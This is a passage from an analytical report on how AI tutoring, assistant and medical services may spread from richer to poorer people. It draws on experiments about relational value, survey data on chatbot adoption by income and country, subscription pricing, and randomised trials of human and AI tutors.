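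Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, offered 118 people the chance to buy a custom T-shirt not sold anywhere else. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, from $15 they had just earned, and then a random draw set the price. A low bid could not lower the price, so people had good reason to bid what the shirt was worth to them. Everyone who bid enough got a shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who would be barred from bidding. The median bid was $2.50 when everybody could bid and $5 when some people could not.

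A second experiment auctioned a single shirt in each group, with 274 people in all. Barring people from bidding at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, a large effect given that the average across the experiment was $1.41. Ordinary economics predicts the opposite, because bidders with fewer rivals can win with lower bids. Barring those who had said they wanted the shirt least had a much smaller effect. The bidders seem to have enjoyed having something that another person wanted more and could not get.

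A T-shirt is very different from a tutor or a doctor, and the sums were small. In Imas and Madarász's model, the extra value disappears if the people the seller turns away can buy an equally good substitute elsewhere at the same price. So if an equivalent became widely available, a luxury would lose this part of its value, and the people who already had it would lose something while everyone else gained.

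### Goods that need a person

A good can also lose value because a machine provides it. The political scientist Carole Uhlaner used the term "relational goods" in 1989 for things that people can have only with particular others, such as friendship or the feeling of belonging to a movement. The economist Benedetto Gui applied the idea to ordinary business. A barber provides a haircut, but the meeting between barber and customer may also produce a relationship that both of them value. Luigino Bruni, another Italian economist, stressed that it matters who the other person is and why they are being kind. For example, attention from a friend is worth less to someone who learns that the friend was paid for it.

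In this sense, only part of what a paid tutor or doctor provides is a relational good. A pupil may work harder for a teacher whose good opinion she wants. A patient may be comforted that a doctor who has seen many people die is taking his fear seriously. Software can produce the same words, so the question is whether they have the same effect on someone who knows they came from software.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing only the label. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote the replies, but some participants were led to believe that a person had. Those participants rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who knew it came from an AI. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and smaller for those that mainly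 showed understanding. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also found the reply less empathic.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied who wrote each message and who readers were told had written it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed the author was an AI. The result can differ for readers who do not need comfort themselves. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), outsiders judging replies to other people's troubles rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were the AI's.

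The label matters for practical advice as well. In two studies with 2,280 participants, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people identical answers to medical questions. Those who thought an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, found the answers less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow them. This part of the loss has more to do with doubts about the AI's competence than with wanting someone to care, so it may fade more easily as people see AI do well.

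### Whether people pay more for a human

People's ratings may differ from their choices. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, and about 26 percent when a computer would, although the description said both were equally accurate. In further experiments, the researchers traced this reluctance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unique about each patient. The reluctance faded when the description said that the AI tailored its advice to the individual.

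Imas has studied prices directly, in work with Graelin Mandel on physical art prints. He reports in *What will be scarce?* that people bid 44 percent more for a human-made image when only one copy existed than when there were many. For an AI-generated image, they bid 21 percent more. He thinks AI involvement makes an object seem endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. However, these percentages measure the premium for exclusivity. They don't show how much more people would pay for a human-made print than for an AI-generated one if neither were exclusive.

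Imas forecasts from results like these that a "relational sector" will grow as AI makes other things cheap. He defines it as the part of the economy where human involvement is part of a product's value, and includes teachers, nurses and therapists. He argues that richer people already spend more on such things. The top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth in 2022, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also points to Starbucks, which cut back its automation and hired more baristas after deciding that hospitality brought customers in.

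The evidence from spending is suggestive at best, because a family that pays for an expensive restaurant may want the food or the view, and one that pays high tuition fees may want the degree. Extending the findings on art prints to teachers is also a guess, since a parent may not care whether another child gets an identical lesson. But the art experiment does make it plausible that some buyers will keep treating human work as different when the machine's product looks the same.

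Imas cites Saffron Huang's prediction that today's luxuries in human services will become the baseline for future consumers, which is the Varian rule applied to services provided by people. Hayek's arithmetic rules out a full-time human tutor for every child, but a weekly lesson is feasible. If each tutor taught 25 one-hour lessons a week, two million tutors, or a little over 1 percent of the American workforce, could teach each of the country's roughly 50 million schoolchildren once a week. AI could do other work and free people to teach, provided that someone pays them.

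### Human contact as a luxury

A darker forecast is that the rich will have people and everyone else will have screens. The journalist Nellie Bowles made this case in *Human Contact Is Now a Luxury Good*, a 2019 *New York Times* article. She described a retired man on a low income in Massachusetts whose companion was an animated cat on a tablet. At the time, workers watched him through the camera and typed the cat's replies.

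Part of the claim fits the data. In 2019 the charity Common Sense Media found that American teenagers in lower-income homes spent 8 hours and 32 minutes a day on screen entertainment, compared with 6 hours and 49 minutes in higher-income homes. But few of those hours replaced a paid tutor or nurse, and the teenagers must have spent many of them on messages and videos from other people.

The rich have always had more undivided attention from trained people they pay, but human contact as a whole is not a luxury. Bianchi and Vohs (2016) analysed two large American surveys covering about 118,000 people and found that those with higher incomes spent less time socialising and more time alone. They saw less of their families and neighbours but more of their friends. A poor family is more likely to need a grandmother or a neighbour to look after the children.

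So the claim has to be about replacement. If a clinic replaces its nurse with a screen, its patients have lost something. If they had no nurse before, the screen may be a gain, even though richer patients elsewhere still see a person. The man in Bowles's article was fond of his cat, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have had a human companion. People who lost human help and people who never had it would look the same in a survey of who uses AI, so these surveys need to record what people used before.

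People may also stop minding that a machine has replaced a person. In 1929 and 1930 the American musicians' union ran newspaper advertisements against recorded music in cinemas, which it considered a poor substitute for an orchestra, but audiences accepted it almost at once. Most of the label experiments measured first reactions lasting minutes, which people who grow up with AI tutors may not share. But concerts survived recorded music, and people still pay much more for a concert ticket than for a recording.

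For some purposes people already prefer a machine. Lucas and colleagues (2014) had participants answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person did. A patient with an embarrassing symptom may feel the same way, as may a pupil who needs to ask the same question for the fifth time and doesn't want to see the teacher lose patience. In these cases the absence of a person is part of what makes the service good, so the rich, who had human tutors and doctors, may have had the worse version.

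The table below divides each of the three services into parts, based on the evidence above. The division is this report's own analysis, and no single study has measured it.

| | Functional part: what the service gets done | Positional part: what shrinks when everyone has it | Relational part: what depends on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Explains, sets exercises and corrects mistakes. Other pupils' learning takes nothing away from it. | Large where exams decide who gets a fixed number of places. | Encouragement from someone whose opinion the pupil values. Some pupils would rather not be watched. |
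| Assistant | Books, reminds, writes and arranges. Most of this is worth the same if others have it too. | Moderate. Getting the last table or the best price is harder when everyone's assistant is trying. Having staff also signals status. | Small for routine tasks, larger where the job needs loyalty, discretion or personal contacts. |
| Doctor | Diagnoses, prescribes and treats. A neighbour's good health does no harm and may help. | Small for health itself, but large for a place at the front of a queue for a busy specialist. | Large for bad news, fear and long illness. Small or negative for routine or embarrassing questions. |

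## Usage data: is AI spreading from rich to poor?

About half of American adults now use a chatbot, whatever its shortcomings as a tutor or doctor. Surveys record how use varies with income, so a forecaster can test on AI itself whether richer people adopt it first and how long poorer people take to follow, instead of inferring this from dishwashers and video recorders.

### What counts as use

Published estimates of how many US adults use AI range from about a quarter to more than half, mostly because researchers count different things. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked 5,119 adults whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and how often. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) counts people who use any generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request.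 The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey as Bick, Blandin and Deming, but counts only workers who used such software for their job in the past week. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* uses anonymised records of device activity to estimate how many people used a generative AI product during the period it covers.

| Americans | What counts as use | When | Share |
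|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 64 (Bick and colleagues) | Any generative AI, ever | 2025 | 54.6% |
| All adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | A chatbot, ever | February 2026 | 49% |
| Employed, aged 18 to 64 (FRED Blog) | For work, in the past week | Spring 2026 | 39.2% |
| Aged 15 to 64 (Microsoft) | A product, in the quarter | Early 2026 | 31.3% |
| All adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | A chatbot, daily | February 2026 | about 25% |

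The first two rows include both people who tried ChatGPT once and people who rely on it every morning. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* shows how much the share of users depends on the frequency of use being measured. In its August 2024 survey, 39.4 percent of respondents said they used generative AI, about 32 percent had used it in the past week, and 10.6 percent had used it every day that week.

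Worldwide counts differ even more. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64, or about a billion, used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The World Bank's June 2026 blog post *Making AI work* puts monthly users at over three billion. Different definitions are unlikely to explain a threefold gap, so the worldwide total is very uncertain. Comparisons between groups within one survey are safer, because the same definition applies to everyone.

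### Rich and poor households

Pew asked all income groups the same question in the same week, so its results are the best recent evidence on the order in which they adopted AI. The survey also asked about smart devices, most of which cost money.

| Percent who use or own, February 2026 | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 41 | 49 | 66 | 1.6 |
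| Smartwatch | 31 | 39 | 47 | 1.5 |
| Smart speaker | 27 | 37 | 46 | 1.7 |
| Smart thermostat | 7 | 11 | 22 | 3.1 |
| Robot vacuum with AI features | 7 | 13 | 23 | 3.3 |

Better-off people are ahead on chatbots, as the rule expects. What is odd is that a chatbot, which anyone with a phone and a connection can use for nothing, has spread about as unequally as a watch that costs hundreds of dollars. Price can't be the main reason. (The last row also suggests that few lower-income adults have any of the housecleaning robots Varian predicted.)

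Awareness explains some of the gap. A fifth of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4 percent of upper-income adults. Among those who had heard of them, about 51 percent of the lower-income group and 69 percent of the upper-income group used one. If lower-income adults were as likely as upper-income adults to have heard of chatbots, and those who had heard of them used them at the same rate as now, the share of lower-income adults using them would rise from 41 to about 49 percent, closing a third of the gap. Kaldasch's point that word of mouth can delay the spread of a product people can already afford seems to apply here.

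Gottfried and colleagues also gave non-users a list of five possible reasons. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use a chatbot was one. The list did not include price, so we can't rule it out from this survey, but few people would give price as a reason for not using a free product.

The lag is short by historical standards. In February 2026, 41 percent of lower-income adults were using chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the upper-income group could have passed that level at most three years and three months earlier. Varian's faster timetable is ten years. Any estimate of when lower-income adults will reach 66 percent is a guess. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT use among all adults rising from 23 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2026,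 about ten points a year. At that pace, the remaining 25 points would take two and a half years. But about seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year, so the lower-income group may level off well short of 66 percent.

Chatbot use among young adults has predicted later use by all adults better than use among the rich has. In the same Pew figures, 33 percent of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT in 2023 and 43 percent in 2024. The whole adult population reached similar levels about two years later, with 34 percent in 2025 and 44 percent in 2026. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may have slightly affected the last figure.

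Education also seems to matter more than income. In Pew's 2025 survey, about half of adults with a bachelor's degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Since degrees, office jobs and high incomes tend to go together, part of the income gap must reflect schooling and work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found the highest use in business, finance, computing and management jobs and the lowest in personal services. Cleaners and care workers have less reason than accountants to use a chatbot at work, whatever they earn.

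### Richer and poorer countries

Microsoft publishes separate averages for the Global North (roughly, the rich countries) and the Global South. Its *Global AI adoption in 2025* gives the figures for late 2025, and its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) gives those for the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the second-quarter figures in *微软报告* (2026).

| Percent of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
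|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between North and South has hardly changed. Usage is growing by about the same proportion in both, which adds more points in the North because it started higher. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would take about four years to reach the North's present level. That is similar to the lag of five years or less that Comin and Mestieri found in the arrival of recent technologies.

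OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. But a country that starts from a low base can grow faster and still fall further behind. If use rises from 1 to 3 percent in one country and from 30 to 40 percent in another, it has tripled in the first and grown by only a third in the second, yet the gap between them has widened by eight points. The study that OpenAI was summarizing, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, also found faster growth in poorer countries, and estimated that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its launch.

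National income is at best a rough guide to AI use. In early 2026, use in France, at 47.8 percent, was far higher than in the richer United States, and the United Arab Emirates led the world at 70.1 percent. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, reported in January that income per person explained differences in Claude use well, with each 1 percent of extra income associated with 0.7 percent more use. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would use Claude about a fifth as much, so use would be less unequal than income. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The strong overall pattern comes from comparing very rich countries with very poor ones.

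Claude's users are a small and technical group, but their usage became slightly more concentrated among countries while it spread out within one rich country, the United States. Anthropic (2026) found in March that the twenty countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48 percent of the total, up from 45 percent. Within the United States, the share of the ten leading states fell from 40 to 38 percent. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from Sood and Van den Bulte's findings on consumer goods.

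People in rich and poor countries also use free chatbots differently. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* analysed conversations with one and found that schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, especially poor ones, while leisure made up a larger share of use in rich ones. This suggests that some students are already using AI for help they would otherwise not get, although conversation logs can't show whether they had a tutor before.

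### A luxury stage measured in months

ChatGPT was free at first, so everyone who signed up in December 2022 got the same chatbot, whatever their income. The $20 monthly subscription, ChatGPT Plus, came about two months after the launch, which reverses the order in Varian's rule.

Since then, OpenAI has usually given new features to subscribers first, which has created a small luxury stage of varying length.

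| In ChatGPT | Paying users | Free users | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| Models that reason at length before answering | September 2024 | January 2025 | under 5 months |
| Deep research, which writes reports from many web pages | February 2025 | April 2025, in a lighter version | under 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | none |

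Competition probably shortened these waits. Microsoft's Bing already offered GPT-4 for free in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free reasoning model eleven days before OpenAI gave one to its free users. In Foellmi and colleagues' model, too, outsiders have more reason than a luxury's seller to make the mass-market version.

By the time GPT-5 arrived, plans differed mainly in how much of it people could use. Free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. Plus subscribers could send 160 every three hours, more than 25 times as many per hour. These were the prices in January 2026, in dollars a month:

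| | Free | Budget | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 0 | 8 | 20 | 200 |
| Google (Gemini) | 0 | 8 | 20 | 250 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 0 | – | 20 | 100 or 200 |

The premium plans offer stronger versions, higher limits or both. Anthropic's, for instance, allow five or twenty times as much use as its standard plan. A $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year, or 0.6 percent of the income of the $400,000 household in the earlier price model. At the same share, the $80,000 household would pay $40 a month and the $20,000 household $10. The middle household could therefore buy the standard plan and the poor one the budget plan, so each income group would pay for a different amount of the same service.

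Companies can also charge less where people earn less. OpenAI introduced its budget plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month (about $4.50 at the time), and later that year offered it free for twelve months to new Indian subscribers. The price model assumes one price for everyone, so it overstates the wait in countries where companies charge less.

### From having it to using it well

If nearly everyone can open a chatbot, the gap may move to how much people use it and what they get out of it. At work, the number of users has grown more than the amount each one uses AI. According to the FRED Blog, the share of workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of all working hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 percent to 6.3 percent. If users work average hours,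 they used AI for about 15 percent of their working time in 2024 and 16 percent in 2026. These figures rely on people's own estimates.

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which they performed and which they used AI for. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but the share passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six and for no single task. People with the same job and the same duties often differ in whether they use AI, so access and occupation cannot fully explain who uses it.

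Using AI for one task seems to lead people to use it for others. Workers whose jobs included a task for which AI is popular were more likely to use it for their remaining tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make when they find a task where the benefit is obvious. If they are right, office workers learn during working hours, while kitchen and warehouse workers have to learn alone in their free time. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links differences in AI use within and between the United States and Europe to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

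Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was three points among very similar requests, and four after further adjustments for country, model and type of use. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. Some of the advantage is probably selection, because people who got poor results may have left before six months were up. If practice accounts for the rest, people who start late will be behind for a while even with the same software. That disadvantage could fade with time, as the effect of a late start does in Comin and Mestieri's equation.

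Money matters more for demanding work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) measured computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Work conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about the tasks of the worst-paid third. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the typical conversation, while an explanation took about a fifth as many as the typical conversation. A free plan can therefore supply many explanations with the tokens needed to build one app.

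Even subscribers often don't use the best model for teaching. In Anthropic's March data, people chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34 percent of software developers' tasks but only 12 percent of tutors' tasks. Anthropic suggests that cheaper models may already handle most educational requests well, or that students may be saving their usage allowance. The gap between a standard and a premium plan would matter little for tutoring if cheaper models are good enough, but it would matter a great deal to students who are rationing their use.

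### Yesterday's best and today's best

The two prices relevant to the rule have moved in opposite directions. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman put the fall at about tenfold every twelve months, citing a 150-fold drop between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But OpenAI's list price for text sent to the model fell only twelvefold between the two, from $30 to $2.50 per million tokens. The larger figure fits only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 15 cents per million tokens.

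The research group Epoch AI made a more careful estimate in March 2025. For several standard tests, it chose target scores and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach each one. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. One weakness of this method is that developers may train small models to do well on well-known tests. Another is that the price per token is a poor guide to the total bill when newer models write thousands of extra tokens while reasoning. But even the slowest of these declines is much faster than the fall in price of any household appliance.

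Meanwhile the price of the best plan went up. The most expensive ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in 2023 and $200 from December 2024, and Google added a $250 plan in May 2025. The earlier lag formula gives very different waits for the two prices. The last row assumes the best plan stays at its present price while incomes grow 2 percent a year.

| Price falls each year by | From $400,000 to $80,000 | From $400,000 to $20,000 | From $400,000 to $2,000 |
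|---|---|---|---|
| 900-fold (Epoch's fastest) | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 50-fold (Epoch's median) | 5 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10-fold (Altman) | 8 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Nothing (the best plan) | 80 years | 150 years | 265 years |

Both kinds of wait can exist at once. Suppose the best plan always costs $200 a month, and anything it can do becomes ten times cheaper each year. The $20,000 household then gets each improvement sixteen months after the rich household does. As long as progress continues, its service keeps improving but never catches up.

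A sixteen-month delay does more harm the faster AI improves, but the harm also depends on what people use it for. A child learning fractions probably loses little by using last year's model, which could already explain them. A tenant using that model in a lawsuit may be at a considerable disadvantage if the landlord has this year's. The Varian rule describes the child's case well. In contests, even a short lag matters, because the rich will have a newer model by the time it ends.

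### What a lower price cannot fix

Some people could not use AI even if it were free. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it, such as electricity, an internet connection and computing. The International Telecommunication Union counted 2.2 billion people offline in 2025, so many of the four billion must already be online but lack something else, such as a suitable device. In some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia, fewer than one person in ten uses AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak skills, data and institutions as obstacles, and recommends cheap tools built for a single task in local languages.

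Cheaper tokens don't remove these obstacles. A village without power gains nothing when a model becomes fifty times cheaper. The lag there depends on how quickly electricity, phones and networks spread, and the older records are the better guide to that. However, a phone needs less power and infrastructure than a refrigerator, and people who already have a phone with a data connection don't need to buy anything else.

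Language is also a barrier. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material for training models. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text could take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another, which makes the user pay more or reach a limit sooner. Later models have narrowed such differences. Use seems to grow quickly when models improve in a language. Microsoft credits better performance in Asian languages with part of the growth in Asia in early 2026. In Japan, use rose from 22.5 to 24.7 percent in the following quarter, the largest proportional gain that IT之家 reported for any country.

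Computing capacity limits the best services in particular. Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people a $200-a-month plan at today's price would cost nearly $20 trillion a year, about a sixth of everything the world produces. A $20 plan for everyone would cost a tenth of that. The price of a plan differs from the cost of running it, and cheaper computing will bring both down, but an assistant that works for hours needs far more chips and electricity than one that answers a few questions. Until there are enough chips and electricity, companies have to ration the strongest models, with message limits for people who pay little and high prices for those who want more.

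## AI tutors: what trials of human and machine tutoring show

Generating explanations takes little computing power, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to keep AI tutors from most pupils. These tutors are equivalent to the human ones that rich families hire only if pupils learn as much from them. Many people who forecast a tutor for every child overestimate how much pupils learn from human tutors.

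### The two-sigma claim

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a tutor scored two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class. This difference, known as the two-sigma effect, would lift an average pupil to about the 98th percentile. The blogger mathchops, in *A Lesson For AI Tutors*, compares it to raising an SAT score from 1100 to 1500, and notes that both Altman and Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching charity Khan Academy, have cited Bloom's study.

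Bloom's data came from experiments by two graduate students, described in Lumen Learning's *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail*. The graduate students randomly assigned pupils to three groups. The first had normal lessons in a class of 25 to 30. The second had similar lessons, but got detailed feedback on tests and could retake equivalent tests until they had mastered the material. Pupils in the third worked with a tutor, alone or with one or two others.

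The tutored pupils also had the extra tests and feedback, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of tutoring. The untutored group that could retake its tests beat the ordinary class by about one standard deviation, which suggests that testing and feedback could account for half of the famous effect. The lessons also lasted only about three weeks, and the final test covered only what they taught. Gains tend to be much larger on such narrow tests than on a general exam.

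The policy researcher Paul von Hippel (2024), in *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, points out that nobody has replicated the result. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed decades of experiments, mostly in science and mathematics, and estimated the average effect of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations. Software that checked each step of a pupil's work did almost as well, at 0.76. Machines could nearly match human tutors in short experiments more than a decade before ChatGPT, but this did not give every child a tutor.

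### What human tutors achieve in schools

The average effect in schools is smaller still. In *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan combined 96 randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, which they later revised to 0.29. None of the trials found a gain near two standard deviations. An effect of 0.29 moves an average pupil to about the 61st percentile, which is large by the standards of education research. Effects were larger when the tutors were teachers or trained classroom assistants rather than volunteers or parents, when the pupils were young, and when sessions took place during the school day.

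Tutoring helps younger pupils much more than older ones. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) reports an average effect of 0.41 for children in kindergarten or younger, but only 0.13 for pupils in grades 6 to 11, roughly ages 11 to 17. Most of the decline comes from reading programmes, which help older pupils less.

Effects also shrink as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, pooled 282 randomised trials. When they kept only those most like a large American programme that aims to raise standardised test scores, the effects were a third to a half as large as in the full sample. Large programmes may struggle to find enough good tutors, be run less carefully, or include pupils who need less help. If the average of 0.29 shrank by the same proportion, a large programme would raise scores by 0.10 to 0.15.

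This matters for the Varian rule because a human service can also get worse as it spreads. Comparing an AI tutor that reaches a million pupils with a small, carefully run human programme is unfair to the AI unless the human programme could also reach a million pupils.

The tutoring in these trials also differs from what rich families buy. Most trials gave a tutor to pupils who were behind, and the school chose the tutor. A rich family can pick an experienced tutor, replace one the child dislikes and pay for years of lessons, often for a child who is already doing well. Few such families would let a researcher decide by lottery whether their child gets a tutor, so the effect of the most expensive tutoring is largely unknown. It could be well above 0.29, or below it if the child already has good teachers.

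### More than explanations

A tutor does more than explain things. An appointment with a person gets the pupil to sit down and work at a fixed time. During the lesson, the tutor can see when the pupil has stopped trying or has nodded without understanding. Many pupils do their exercises partly because the tutor will know the following week whether they did.

Matthew Kraft, who led the study of 282 trials, told Education Week (2026) that AI cannot ensure "high attendance, sustained tutoring over time, and strong relationships", which he considers basic to successful tutoring. The writer José Luis Ricón reached a similar view before chatbots existed. In conclusions reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he judged that carefully designed software could take over instruction, but that teachers' ways of motivating pupils might be harder to copy. If they are right, AI tutors should do best in trials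 where something other than the software gets pupils to work.

### One session at a time

Good trials of AI in education are scarce. In a November review for a Stanford University research centre, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) found only 52 studies that could show cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 papers. Most of the newer studies took place in universities rather than schools. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently.

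The most impressive results come from single sessions. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students two lessons, one in a well-run class with group exercises and one from an AI tutor built for the course. Students learned about twice as much from the AI tutor, measured by a test straight afterwards, and most took less time. The researchers had written worked solutions into the tutor's instructions, so it rarely had to work out an answer itself. The students were also capable and taking the course for credit, so few needed someone to make them work.

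*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors. Its 2,383 participants practised questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than a margin set by the researchers. One AI tutor matched the human tutors and cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. In mathematics, faster replies were associated with more messages from the student, more correct practice and larger gains, so speeding up replies may partly solve the problem of keeping learners at work.

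*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the learning company Eedi ran in British schools. When one of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 made a revealing mistake in an online maths exercise, a chat window opened. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others Google's model drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils later solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic after help from the AI, and 60.7 percent after help from a human alone. The trial shows that the AI's messages were good enough, but because pupils believed they were talking to a person in both cases, it did not test whether they would put in as much effort for a machine.

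AI can also improve human tutors. Rose Wang and colleagues ran a trial of Tutor CoPilot in which about 900 tutors taught 1,800 American pupils from low-income schools by chat over two months. Half of the tutors received suggestions from AI as they worked, and their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was larger for pupils of the least experienced and lowest-rated tutors, who began asking more guiding questions and giving away fewer answers. Large programmes have to hire less experienced tutors, so this could help to solve the problem of scale that Kraft and colleagues identified, although each lesson still takes a person's time.

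### Whole terms in schools and universities

Longer trials have had much less consistent results. Pupils in Ghana used a maths tutor called Rori on WhatsApp in two school sessions a week. In a World Bank programme in Nigeria, pupils practised English after school with Microsoft's chatbot, guided by a teacher. In Sierra Leone, teachers built half of their maths lessons around Google's Gemini, and each pair of pupils shared a device, according to *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) by Google and its partner Fab AI.

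Two trials took place in the same school district in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed about 2,500 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 who were behind in maths. Some grades spent their daily catch-up sessions on Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints but not answers. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave pupils a single assignment on a practice platform, with or without an AI tutor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI study assistant to their courses.

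| | Learners | Length | Compared with | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | about 1,000 pupils | 8 months | Ordinary lessons, with less time on maths | +0.36 |
| Nigeria | 759 pupils | 6 weeks | No after-school lessons | +0.23 in English |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils | 8 weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | about 2,500 pupils | 2 school years | Other catch-up lessons, often with software | +0.06 a year, +0.08 in the second |
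| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | over 6,000 pupils | 1 assignment | The same software without AI | No clear overall gain a week later |
| Maryland (Liu and colleagues) | 2,379 undergraduates | 1 semester | The same or similar courses without the AI | −0.29 to −0.37 in final grades |

The effect tends to be smaller where the alternative is better. In Ghana and Nigeria, the pupils with AI also had more lessons, so some of the gain must come from the extra time. In Sierra Leone the time was equal, but qualified teachers are scarce, and the AI came with tablets or computers and a set structure for each lesson. The true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. In Tennessee the other pupils already had small-group teaching, and in most schools they also had practice software.

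The Khanmigo trial is the longest. Its figure of 0.06 understates the benefit to pupils who took part all year, because it includes many who had caught up and left the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of participation in the second year produced a gain of 0.14, the number Khan chose to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is a fair estimate of the whole programme's effect, but not of the AI's, because earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains per hour of practice. The exercises alone could therefore explain the result.

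The other Tennessee trial is a better test of what AI adds, because both groups used the same software. Pupils with the AI worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, the only sign of a benefit was among pupils who had to keep trying until they answered three questions in a row correctly. In that group, pupils with the AI did about three percentage points better on the first exercise they had practised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial covered a single assignment, which may be too short to show much.

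### When the AI does the work

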